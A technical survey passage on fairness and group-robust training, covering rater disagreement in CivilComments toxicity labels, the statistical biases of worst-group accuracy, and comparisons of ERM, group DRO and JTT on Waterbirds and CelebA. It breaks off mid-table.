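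Sources differ on how many people rated each comment. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) gives at least ten for every comment in the WILDS version. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives four to ten for the full dataset, with extra raters for the most uncertain comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) counted the votes on 1.25 million comments from reply threads and found that 66% had exactly four raters and 14% had ten or more. Most of those comments presumably have no identity labels, so the WILDS comments may have had more raters. Because the most uncertain comments got extra raters, the four-rater column probably overstates the flips among contested comments.

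Yue also compared one randomly chosen rater for each comment with the majority of its other raters. When the others called a comment toxic, the one rater agreed only 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. A classifier trained on offensive tweets reached a kappa of 0.53 against the majority of all raters. A good classifier can apparently predict the majority label better than a single rater does, so a single rater's agreement with the labels is not an upper limit for a network.

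Random flips reduce accuracy more in the toxic groups, for the same reason that labelling errors are concentrated among CelebA's blond men. In an invented set of 1,000 comments, suppose 850 strike nobody as toxic, 50 strike 40% of people as toxic, 50 strike 60%, and 50 strike everybody. Ten raters per comment would label about 110 of them toxic, close to the real share of 11%, including 18 that most people would not call toxic. A classifier that always predicted the true majority view would score 83% on the comments labelled toxic and 99% on the rest. With four raters per comment, its score on the toxic ones would fall to 78%. This suggests that noise alone could substantially lower a good classifier's accuracy on toxic comments, but probably not enough to explain ERM's 57% worst-group accuracy in *Just Train Twice*.

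The raters also saw each comment without the one it replied to. Yue reports that when five new raters judged 9,903 replies with the earlier comment in view, they found 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Because the raters were different, context may not explain the whole drop, but the question put to raters clearly affects the labels.

### Slips and stable opinions

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or a passing mood. Gordon and colleagues tried to remove it and keep only each rater's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. Their method uses 100,696 cases in which a rater saw the same comment again. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability $f$ each time, two of their answers differ with probability

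$$r=2f(1-f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

On comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time. This puts $f$, the chance that a vote differs from the rater's stable opinion, at about 0.18. Correcting for these slips changes the observed share of toxic votes from $p$ to $(p-f)/(1-2f)$. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, the corrected share is about 65%, so slips explain only a little of the disagreement, and about a third of people have a stable opinion that the comment is not toxic.

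Gordon and colleagues next scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Of the stable opinions on comments it flags as toxic, 77% agree with it. But it catches only 49% of all stable opinions that a comment is toxic, because the rest belong to people whom the majority outvoted.

Gordon and colleagues also recomputed the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A real classifier, based on a popular entry in a public competition, had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual opinions. The imaginary classifier got 0.734. They treat 0.734 as the best possible score, but it applies to a classifier that answers only yes or no. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could have a higher AUC.

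A classifier that matched every majority label would agree with 91% of individual opinions on an object-recognition dataset and 99.7% on a test of word meanings. These figures are accuracies, and accuracy would also be high for toxicity because most comments are harmless, so the contrast with toxicity is probably smaller than it seems. The correction for raters' slips is also incomplete. In a check on 2,662 cases where someone had rated the same comment at least three times, it closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between ordinary labels and the opinions established by repeated rating.

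The text of a comment partly predicts whether its label will be disputed. Yadav asked a commercial model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult or a threat. The model's uncertainty across the six questions identified the most disputed quarter of comments with an AUC of 0.75. Its confidence on the single question of whether a comment was toxic identified them no better than chance.

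### Who does the rating

The flip calculation treats raters as interchangeable draws from one population. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a rater's identity affects their ratings. They sampled 25,500 comments from Civil Comments: 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people, and 8,500 without labels for either. They formed three pools of raters in the United States, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Each comment received ratings from five people in each pool, for a total of 382,500 annotations.

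The table compares the first two pools with the third, the control pool. An odds ratio above 1 means the pool was more likely than the control pool to see the quality being rated. A large difference means two pools' average scores for a comment differed by at least one step on the rating scale.

| Quality | Odds ratio, LGBTQ raters | Odds ratio, African American raters | Large difference, LGBTQ | Large difference, African American |
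|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity** | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| **Identity attack** | 1.10 | 1.06 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| **Insult** | 1.08 | 0.94 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| **Profanity** | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| **Threat** | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The average differences in toxicity ratings are tiny. If control raters called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would mean that LGBTQ raters called about 10.4% toxic. Differences on individual comments are larger, but they go in both directions and largely cancel out in the averages. About 71% of the comments with a large difference in toxicity ratings mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no difference.

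One disputed comment is a sarcastic remark that a man was not brown enough to be called a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic, but none of the African American raters did, perhaps because they read it as a complaint about racism. Another comment points out that a killer was black and his victims white, then adds "Jus' sayin'". All the African American raters found it toxic, but none of the control raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, found a comment toxic for calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

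Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and only five people from each pool rated each comment. If 40% of the people in each pool would call a comment toxic, the majority votes of two random groups of five would still disagree 43% of the time. The study doesn't compare two control pools, which would show how much of the 12% is due to chance. The link with identity mentions is more convincing, but it could also arise partly because raters in every pool are more divided on those comments.

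The choice of rater pool can change what a classifier learns. Goyal and colleagues trained three BERT models, one on each pool's ratings. On the Civil Comments test data, the AUC was 0.903 with control ratings, 0.914 with African American ratings and 0.869 with LGBTQ ratings. On HateCheck, a separate test of hate-speech detection, the LGBTQ-trained model scored highest, at 0.792, and the other two scored 0.746 and 0.709. A comment that supports LGBT people and rejects the idea that gay marriage is a sin got a toxicity score of 0.52 from the control-trained model and 0.12 from the LGBTQ-trained one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the control-trained model would produce a false positive in the group of non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

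### A mention is not a target

The identity labels record which identities a comment mentions, not whom it attacks or who wrote it. A comment that calls a senator an idiot for opposing aid to Muslims is toxic and mentions Muslims, but it insults the senator.

Later papers often misread the identity labels. Duchêne and colleagues call the label the "targeted identity". Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, conclude from the labels that a disproportionate amount of toxic speech is directed at Muslim, transgender or Black users. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) treats the labels as the gender, race and religion of the people who wrote the comments.

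The difference between toxicity and identity attacks affects many comments. Duchêne and colleagues count 14,761 identity attacks, by majority vote, in the full corpus of two million comments. The WILDS version contains about 29,000 toxic comments that mention one of its eight identities. Even if these included every identity attack in the corpus, about half of them would still not be identity attacks by majority vote.

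The identity labels are also thresholded votes, so the flip calculation applies to them too. One rater may count an indirect reference, such as "people who do not believe in any god" (an example from Borkan and colleagues), while another overlooks it. If just under half of the raters mark a comment's only identity mention, the comment drops out of all sixteen groups.

### Whether a mention is a spurious cue

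Koh and colleagues built their version of the dataset to encourage models that avoid "spuriously associating" identity mentions with toxicity. The association can be called spurious because naming a group does not make a comment toxic, and many toxic comments that name a group attack someone else. A classifier should judge what a comment says about people, regardless of which group they belong to.

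An attack on an identity has to refer to that identity, openly or by implication, so the mention of a group in a comment is sometimes part of the core feature. Replacing the group can change the correct label. "Toddlers should not be allowed to vote" is harmless, while "Women should not be allowed to vote" would strike many readers as toxic. In Waterbirds, replacing the lake behind a gull with a forest does not change the correct label.

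The two views explain low accuracy on harmless comments about Black people differently. If the mention is purely spurious, the false alarms suggest that the network has learned a prejudice from its training data, and it should be trained to ignore the mention. If the mention is partly legitimate evidence of toxicity, some false alarms may be close calls on which raters also disagree, such as sarcasm about racism.

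Relying on the identity mention makes a network more likely to flag toxic comments, so it cannot explain a low score on them. On the first view, something else must cause the low score, such as the rarity of toxic comments or noisy labels. On the second view, the network may be using the mention too little, and training it to ignore identities could make it miss more attacks.

Evidence that classifiers give higher toxicity scores to comments with identity mentions does not show whether the labels can be trusted. Yue found that these mentions raised the false-positive rates of text classifiers by up to 3.6 times. The best-scoring model that Duchêne and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.90 for separating harmless comments that mention an identity from toxic comments that do not, and 0.96 for separating toxic comments that mention one from harmless comments that do not. A model would produce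 this pattern if it gave identity words too much weight, or if it correctly used how often comments with those words are toxic in the training data.

It seems too strong to call an identity mention purely spurious when the comment attacks that identity, but reasonable when the comment insults somebody else and names a group in passing. Raters also voted on whether each comment was an identity attack, so researchers could measure a model's accuracy on these two kinds of toxic comment separately. If training a network to ignore identities lowered its accuracy mainly on the attacks, the training probably removed useful evidence along with the bias.

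## Worst-group accuracy and its statistical limits

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a classifier's group accuracies, and the classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least this high. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share of the test data, then $\sum_g q_g A_g \ge \min_g A_g$, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 65% is therefore right at least 65% of the time, whatever the proportions of the groups. This guarantee applies to the true accuracies and assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. In practice, researchers have to estimate the accuracies from a few hundred examples, and the distribution within a group can change.

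### Three scores for one classifier

The adjusted average, the raw test average and the worst-group accuracy can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose that a Waterbirds classifier is right for 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 65% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. With the training counts as weights, the adjusted average is

$$\frac{3498(0.99)+184(0.80)+56(0.65)+1057(0.95)}{4795}=97.0\%.$$

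The raw average accuracy over the test images, which include much larger shares of the two minority groups than the training images, is 87.4%. The worst-group accuracy is 65%. If the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong, its adjusted average would still be 96.2%.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on how the four groups are weighted. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) report that the same ERM networks average 98.1% when the groups are weighted by their training shares and 88.1% when they are weighted equally. The networks' worst-group accuracy was 70.7%. On CelebA, the raw and adjusted averages barely differ because the group proportions in the test set are nearly the same as in the training set.

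### Sampling error

If a group has $n$ independent test examples and the true accuracy is $A$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds on land and 2.2 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA. For group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of 1.1 points at 91.4% accuracy on Waterbirds and 2.3 points at 88.9% on CelebA. A 95% interval around the CelebA score runs from about 84% to 93%, and it should be wider because some of the photographs show the same man.

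Most later papers instead use the ± sign for the spread over repeated training runs. Jo and colleagues give 90.6 ± 0.2 for group DRO on Waterbirds. All of those runs were scored on the same test birds, so the 0.2 measures how much the result depends on the random seed. It does not include the variation expected from testing on another 642 birds, for which the standard error is about six times as large.

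Two classifiers tested on the same photographs tend to make some of the same errors, because some photographs are hard for both. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy therefore depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 10 of the 180 blond men, that standard error is about $\sqrt{10}/180$, or 1.8 points. A lead of one point is about two photographs, well within that error.

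Seven of the methods in Jo and colleagues' CelebA comparison have worst-group accuracies between 88.8% and 91.0%. If blond men are the worst group for all seven, the highest and lowest scores differ by only four correctly classified photographs. Rankings within this range mean very little without a paired test on the individual images.

### Why the minimum is biased

Errors in a single group's score are as likely to raise it as to lower it, more or less. The minimum over several groups picks out whichever score happened to come out low. On average, then, the measured worst-group accuracy is below the true one:

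$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat A_g\right]\le \min_g A_g,$$

where $\hat A_g$ is the measured accuracy of group $g$. The bias grows with the number of groups that are close to being the worst. The table gives the approximate average result for a classifier that is truly 90% accurate on every group, if each group has 180 separate test examples.

| Number of groups | Average measured worst-group accuracy |
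|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 87.7% |
| 8 | 86.8% |
| 16 | 86.1% |

The bias disappears when one group is far behind the rest. In *Just Train Twice*, the ERM network correctly classifies 47.2% of blond men in CelebA and 89.1% of blond women, the next-worst group, so chance will almost never change which group is the worst. Group DRO brings the group accuracies closer together, so its worst-group score is more biased. The true gap between ERM and group DRO is, if anything, slightly larger than in the published scores.

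Differences between groups have a related problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of how much accuracy varies between groups, such as the difference between the best and the worst, exaggerate the true variation. For the variance, they derive the excess exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_g\sigma_g^2,$$

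where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_g$ the standard error for group $g$. A classifier that was 90% accurate on all four CelebA groups would appear to have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between groups, and the blond men alone would account for nine-tenths of the variance behind it. The usual bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the test data, doesn't fix this, because resampling adds noise of its own. Lum and colleagues subtract both kinds of noise. In their example with census income data, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction.

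Chance tends to lower measured worst-group accuracy because it is the minimum over several groups, but it tends to raise the reported result when researchers compare many methods and report the best. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both effects for prompts that instruct a language model to flag toxic comments. They compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on CivilComments. To estimate the gain expected by chance, they resampled the test comments many times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a true advantage over the starting prompt, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points that the best prompt had gained on the original test comments.

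Taking the lowest accuracy across groups made chance gains about three times as large as they were for accuracy on the whole test set. Marchenko and Somov also used MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. When they split the same test examples into ten random groups, without changing any predictions, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero.

Worst-group accuracy can also hide a real gain. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The same could happen on Waterbirds if a training method greatly improved accuracy on waterbirds on land but left accuracy on landbirds on water unchanged.

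### Choosing a model with group labels

Many methods are presented as needing no group labels for training, but they often still use group labels to choose the learning rate, the regularization strength and the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which to stop. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues keep the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy for every method, including ERM, so even the ERM baseline uses group labels.

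*Just Train Twice* measured how much the choice of validation score used for tuning affects three methods that train without group labels. Its own method, JTT, trains a network for a limited time, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first misclassified. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased one performs poorly on. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest losses. The table shows each method's worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, with the settings that maximized each validation score.

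| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

JTT's loss of 40.5 points on CelebA means that it misclassified 73 more of the 180 blond men, far more than sampling error would explain. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training. Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to the length of JTT's first training stage. On Waterbirds, it was high when that stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and dropped when the stage was shorter or longer.

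Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use these CelebA results in their comparison table, which separates methods by whether they had group labels for validation. MaskTune reached 78.0% without group labels. That is 3.1 points (about one standard error) below JTT with labels and 37.4 points above JTT without them.

Two entries in the table need correcting. It lists ERM's 47.2% as a result without group labels, but *Just Train Twice*, which has the same ERM scores, tuned every method for worst-group accuracy, which requires those labels. The table also gives JTT an average accuracy of 88.0% both with and without group labels. The figure without labels is probably a copying error, because one setting of JTT is identical to ordinary training, which averaged 95.6%, and tuning for average accuracy should have given a result close to that.

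Very few labels can be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, which contains about 13 waterbirds on land, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth, which contains about nine blond men. With nine men, each mistake moves the validation score by 11 points, but good and bad settings can differ by 40. In practice, knowing which attribute to label is harder than labeling enough examples, because someone must first notice the spurious correlation.

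*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts earlier methods into three tiers by whether they use group labels for training, for validation only, or not at all. This is clearer than a single ranking, but the middle tier contains both JTT, which uses the labels to choose settings, and last-layer retraining, which can fit part of the model to the validation images. Wei and colleagues mark this use of validation data for fitting separately in their results.

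Another option is to tune on the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels. Marchenko and Somov cite Yang and colleagues' finding that this selects models well. The method probably benefits from the way Waterbirds was built. Half of the waterbirds in its validation set are on land, so a network that relies on the background does badly on the whole class. In CelebA's validation set, however, 94% of the blond people are women, so blond men have little effect on the blond class's accuracy.

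### What changes inside a group

A group's accuracy is itself an average. If 95% of blond men wear no glasses, a classifier that is right on 91% of those men and 60% of the men with glasses has an accuracy of 89% on the whole group. The guarantee that worst-group accuracy gives therefore holds for a test set with more blond men, but not for one in which more of those men wear glasses.

Jo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by changing which members of one minority group appeared in training and which in testing. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses, while those in the test set all wore them. For Waterbirds, they used their harder version, with waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the minority group's test digits by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for five methods that all used group labels in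 training. LISA trains on blends of pairs of images, and PDE starts from a group-balanced set and adds data in stages.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, shifted | Colored MNIST, original | Colored MNIST, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 42.9 |
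| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 50.3 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' extension | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

On CelebA, the four earlier methods lost between 28.7 and 34.7 points. Group DRO's adjusted average fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, so neither that average nor the original worst-group score revealed this loss. The extension, which guards against small changes in the network's internal representation of each image, still lost 18.3 points. The Waterbirds results are harder to interpret because only the shifted version has corrected species labels, and some of the true drops are probably larger than the measured ones.

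The CelebA experiment made blond men look unfamiliar, but it also created a new spurious cue. Removing the blond men in glasses from training left every remaining man in glasses with the label "not blond", so glasses on a man perfectly predicted that label. This cue, which the four groups could not reveal, may explain why the drops were so large. The shifted test group is also small, since few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, and PDE's score varied by 11.2 points between runs. Even so, drops of around 30 points in four different methods are hard to attribute to chance.

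### Measures between the average and the worst case

Worst-group accuracy prepares for a test set made up entirely of the worst group, which is seldom a realistic prospect. Wei and colleagues define a softer measure, δ-worst accuracy:

$$\min_q \sum_g q_g A_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,r)\le\delta.$$

Here $r$ is a reference mixture, such as equal shares, and $D$ measures how far the test mixture $q$ is from it. With $\delta=0$ the metric is the average accuracy under $r$, and with a large enough $\delta$ it is the worst-group accuracy. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and four groups have equal shares in $r$, then $\delta=0.05$ allows the worst group's share to grow from 25% to roughly 39%, and $\delta=0.5$ to roughly 73%.

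The table gives Wei and colleagues' results on CelebA. DROPS, their own method, rescales the outputs of an ERM network without retraining it.

| Method | Equal group weights | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.2 | 73.8 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| JTT | 85.0 | 83.3 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| DROPS | 89.1 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 88.2 |

JTT and DROPS are tied on worst-group accuracy, but DROPS is 3.5 points ahead at $\delta=0.05$. Softer scores also vary less between training runs. ERM's spread was 5.3 points for the worst group and 2.4 at $\delta=0.05$. However, researchers have to choose $\delta$ and the reference mixture, and they could pick values that favour their own method.

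*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports accuracy on the minority group, chosen before testing by its size in the training data. This removes the bias that comes from picking the lowest group accuracy, but it can miss harm to another group. The paper also uses the difference between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy on a test set with no link between attribute and label. On Waterbirds, that difference should be about zero for any classifier because the official test set already has no such link. Replacing the official average with the adjusted average would fix this. For the hypothetical classifier with group accuracies of 99, 80, 65 and 95%, the difference would then be 9.6 points.

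For CivilComments, Marchenko and Somov average the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments within each identity before taking the minimum across identities. They argue that the usual minimum, taken over every combination of identity and label, mostly reflects how often a model predicts "toxic". Published per-group accuracies support their argument. By the usual minimum, Koh and colleagues' class-balanced network is almost 12 points ahead of the ERM network in *Just Train Twice*. When the two labels are averaged first, the networks' worst scores are 74.9% and 74.6%, and the ERM network's worst identity changes from Christian to Black.

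### Diagnosing a group that looks safe

High accuracy on a group can itself depend on the spurious attribute. Mansouri proposes a diagnostic for this based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. It uses two scores for each image: the network's own score for the type of bird, and a background score from a simple classifier fitted to the network's features. The diagnostic then asks how much of the bird score is left in a group after removing whatever the background score can reproduce. In the simplest case the surviving fraction is

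$$1-\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores.

Mansouri applied this to Waterbirds networks from five ERM training runs, considering only groups with above-average accuracy and low loss. Of the two groups that qualified, waterbirds on water had a surviving fraction of 24.8% and landbirds on land had 59.0%, so the rule selected waterbirds on water. He then pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water scenes and 40.6% on land, a fall of 52.6 points. Both tests used the same birds, so the fall cannot be due to some birds being harder to classify, as a gap between two ordinary groups might be.

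The swap is more convincing than the statistic used to choose where to apply it. Picking whichever of the two groups had the lower validation accuracy led to the same choice in all five runs, and the choice reversed every time the group means were subtracted before calculating the statistic. Mansouri also trained networks with a penalty that favours more surviving information. The information measure rose from 0.289 to 0.330, but accuracy still fell by 52.9 points when the background changed.

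## Standard training and group-robust training compared

The usual evidence that standard training (ERM) fails on minority groups comes from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The trained networks classified nearly every training image correctly, even in the smallest groups. Test accuracy averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but was only 60.0% and 41.1% on the worst group.

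These networks fit the rare groups in the training data well. The Waterbirds network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorized many of them instead of learning to recognize a waterbird away from water.

### How group DRO works

ERM minimizes the sum of the group losses $L_g$, each weighted by the group's share of the training set. Group DRO minimizes only the largest of them:

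$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

A simple way to do this would be to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but an earlier algorithm of that kind was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and change them gradually. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss $\ell$ on that example. It then updates the group's weight and the network:

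$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell,$$

rescaling all the weights between the two updates so that they again add up to one. The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes.

Suppose that $\eta_q$ is 0.1, waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0 and landbirds on land have a loss of 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the weight of the waterbirds has grown by a factor of 6.7 relative to the landbirds' weight, so their images have a proportionally larger effect on the network's updates. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a neural network is not.

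### Why regularization matters

A network that fits every training image has a loss near zero in every group, so the ERM solution is already almost optimal for group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss. The group DRO update also barely changes the group weights, because $e^{\eta_q\ell}$ is close to one, or the network's parameters, because the gradients are tiny.

On CelebA, group DRO trained to convergence scored 41.1%, the same as ERM. On Waterbirds it scored 76.9%, 16.9 points higher than ERM. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it scored 66.4% and ERM scored 65.7%. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but the difference on Waterbirds is far larger than the sampling error. Two networks can both fit all the training images and still differ on new ones. Group DRO's weights may have affected which solution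 the network reached before the losses vanished.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In one experiment, they strengthened the L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared network weights to the loss. They raised the multiplier from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In another, they stopped training after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

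| Setting | Method | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | ERM | 100.0 | 60.0 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| Trained to convergence | Group DRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 35.7 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | ERM | 7.1 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
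| One epoch | Group DRO | 74.2 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

Regularization raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO but lowered it under ERM. When a network cannot fit every example, ERM tends to leave errors in small groups because they barely affect the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so those same errors determine its objective. After one epoch, the ERM network on Waterbirds had an adjusted average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Classifying birds by background alone would give 95% on average and zero on the worst group, so the network behaved much like that rule at this stage, as expected from simplicity bias.

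Even with a strong penalty, networks overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, the group DRO network's accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting $C$ to 4 favoured the small groups too much, at the expense of the large ones.

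### Group DRO against simple reweighting

In their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping epoch for ERM, group DRO and a simpler alternative, reweighting, which here means sampling all groups equally often throughout training, regardless of their losses.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
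| ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Reweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Reweighting alone achieved 88% of group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. Group DRO still leads by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2 and 1.5 standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. So these two datasets provide strong evidence that upweighting rare groups helps, but much weaker evidence that the weights need to adapt during training.

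The evidence for adaptive weights is stronger on MultiNLI, where reweighting scored 64.8%, ERM 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why fixed weights can do worse than group DRO. Some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution if the loss is convex, but there may be no such weights if it isn't. In their example with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

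### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) replaces those labels with the mistakes of a first network:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Make a new training set in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
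4. Train a second network on this set with ERM, and use only that network for predictions.

Training of the first network has to stop early because a network trained to convergence would make almost no mistakes on the training data. The table gives the worst-group accuracies from *Just Train Twice*, which uses sixteen groups for CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
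| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments. On CelebA, JTT correctly classified roughly 60 more blond men in the test set than ERM did, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, or about 1,500 extra errors.

JTT relies on the first network's mistakes being mostly examples where the spurious correlation fails, but this is only partly true of the error sets. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up just 19% of it. The published figures imply that landbirds on water made up about 27%, and waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation, about 53%. On CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set were blond women. Waterbirds on water and blond women both have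 the rarer label in their dataset, so JTT works partly by giving that label more weight.

In one experiment, removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters much more than which images the first network got wrong.

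Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when the second network's own mistakes replaced the error set every 10 epochs, and 88.6% when they replaced it every 50. CVaR DRO, which continually recomputes its set of high-loss examples, scored 75.9%. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in that set varied between 1% and 10% during training.

### Class imbalance as a rival explanation

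JTT's error sets raise the possibility that robust methods help mainly by correcting for a rare label rather than a spurious attribute. The Waterbirds training set has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, and CivilComments has 7.8 non-toxic comments for every toxic one.

On Waterbirds, the ERM network in *Just Train Twice* correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 73.3% of landbirds on water. Label rarity cannot fully explain this gap, because landbirds are the common class and class imbalance should have made both groups easier. On CelebA, the ERM network recognized 89.1% of blond women as blond but only 47.2% of blond men. The rarity of the blond label may make any bias against blond men more harmful, but it does not by itself explain the gap, since both groups have that label.

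Idrissi and colleagues tested how well balancing alone works. They balanced either the classes or the groups, either by reweighting, so that each appears equally often in training, or by subsampling, which discards examples until all are the same size. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and compared them by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with the spread over five runs.

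| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
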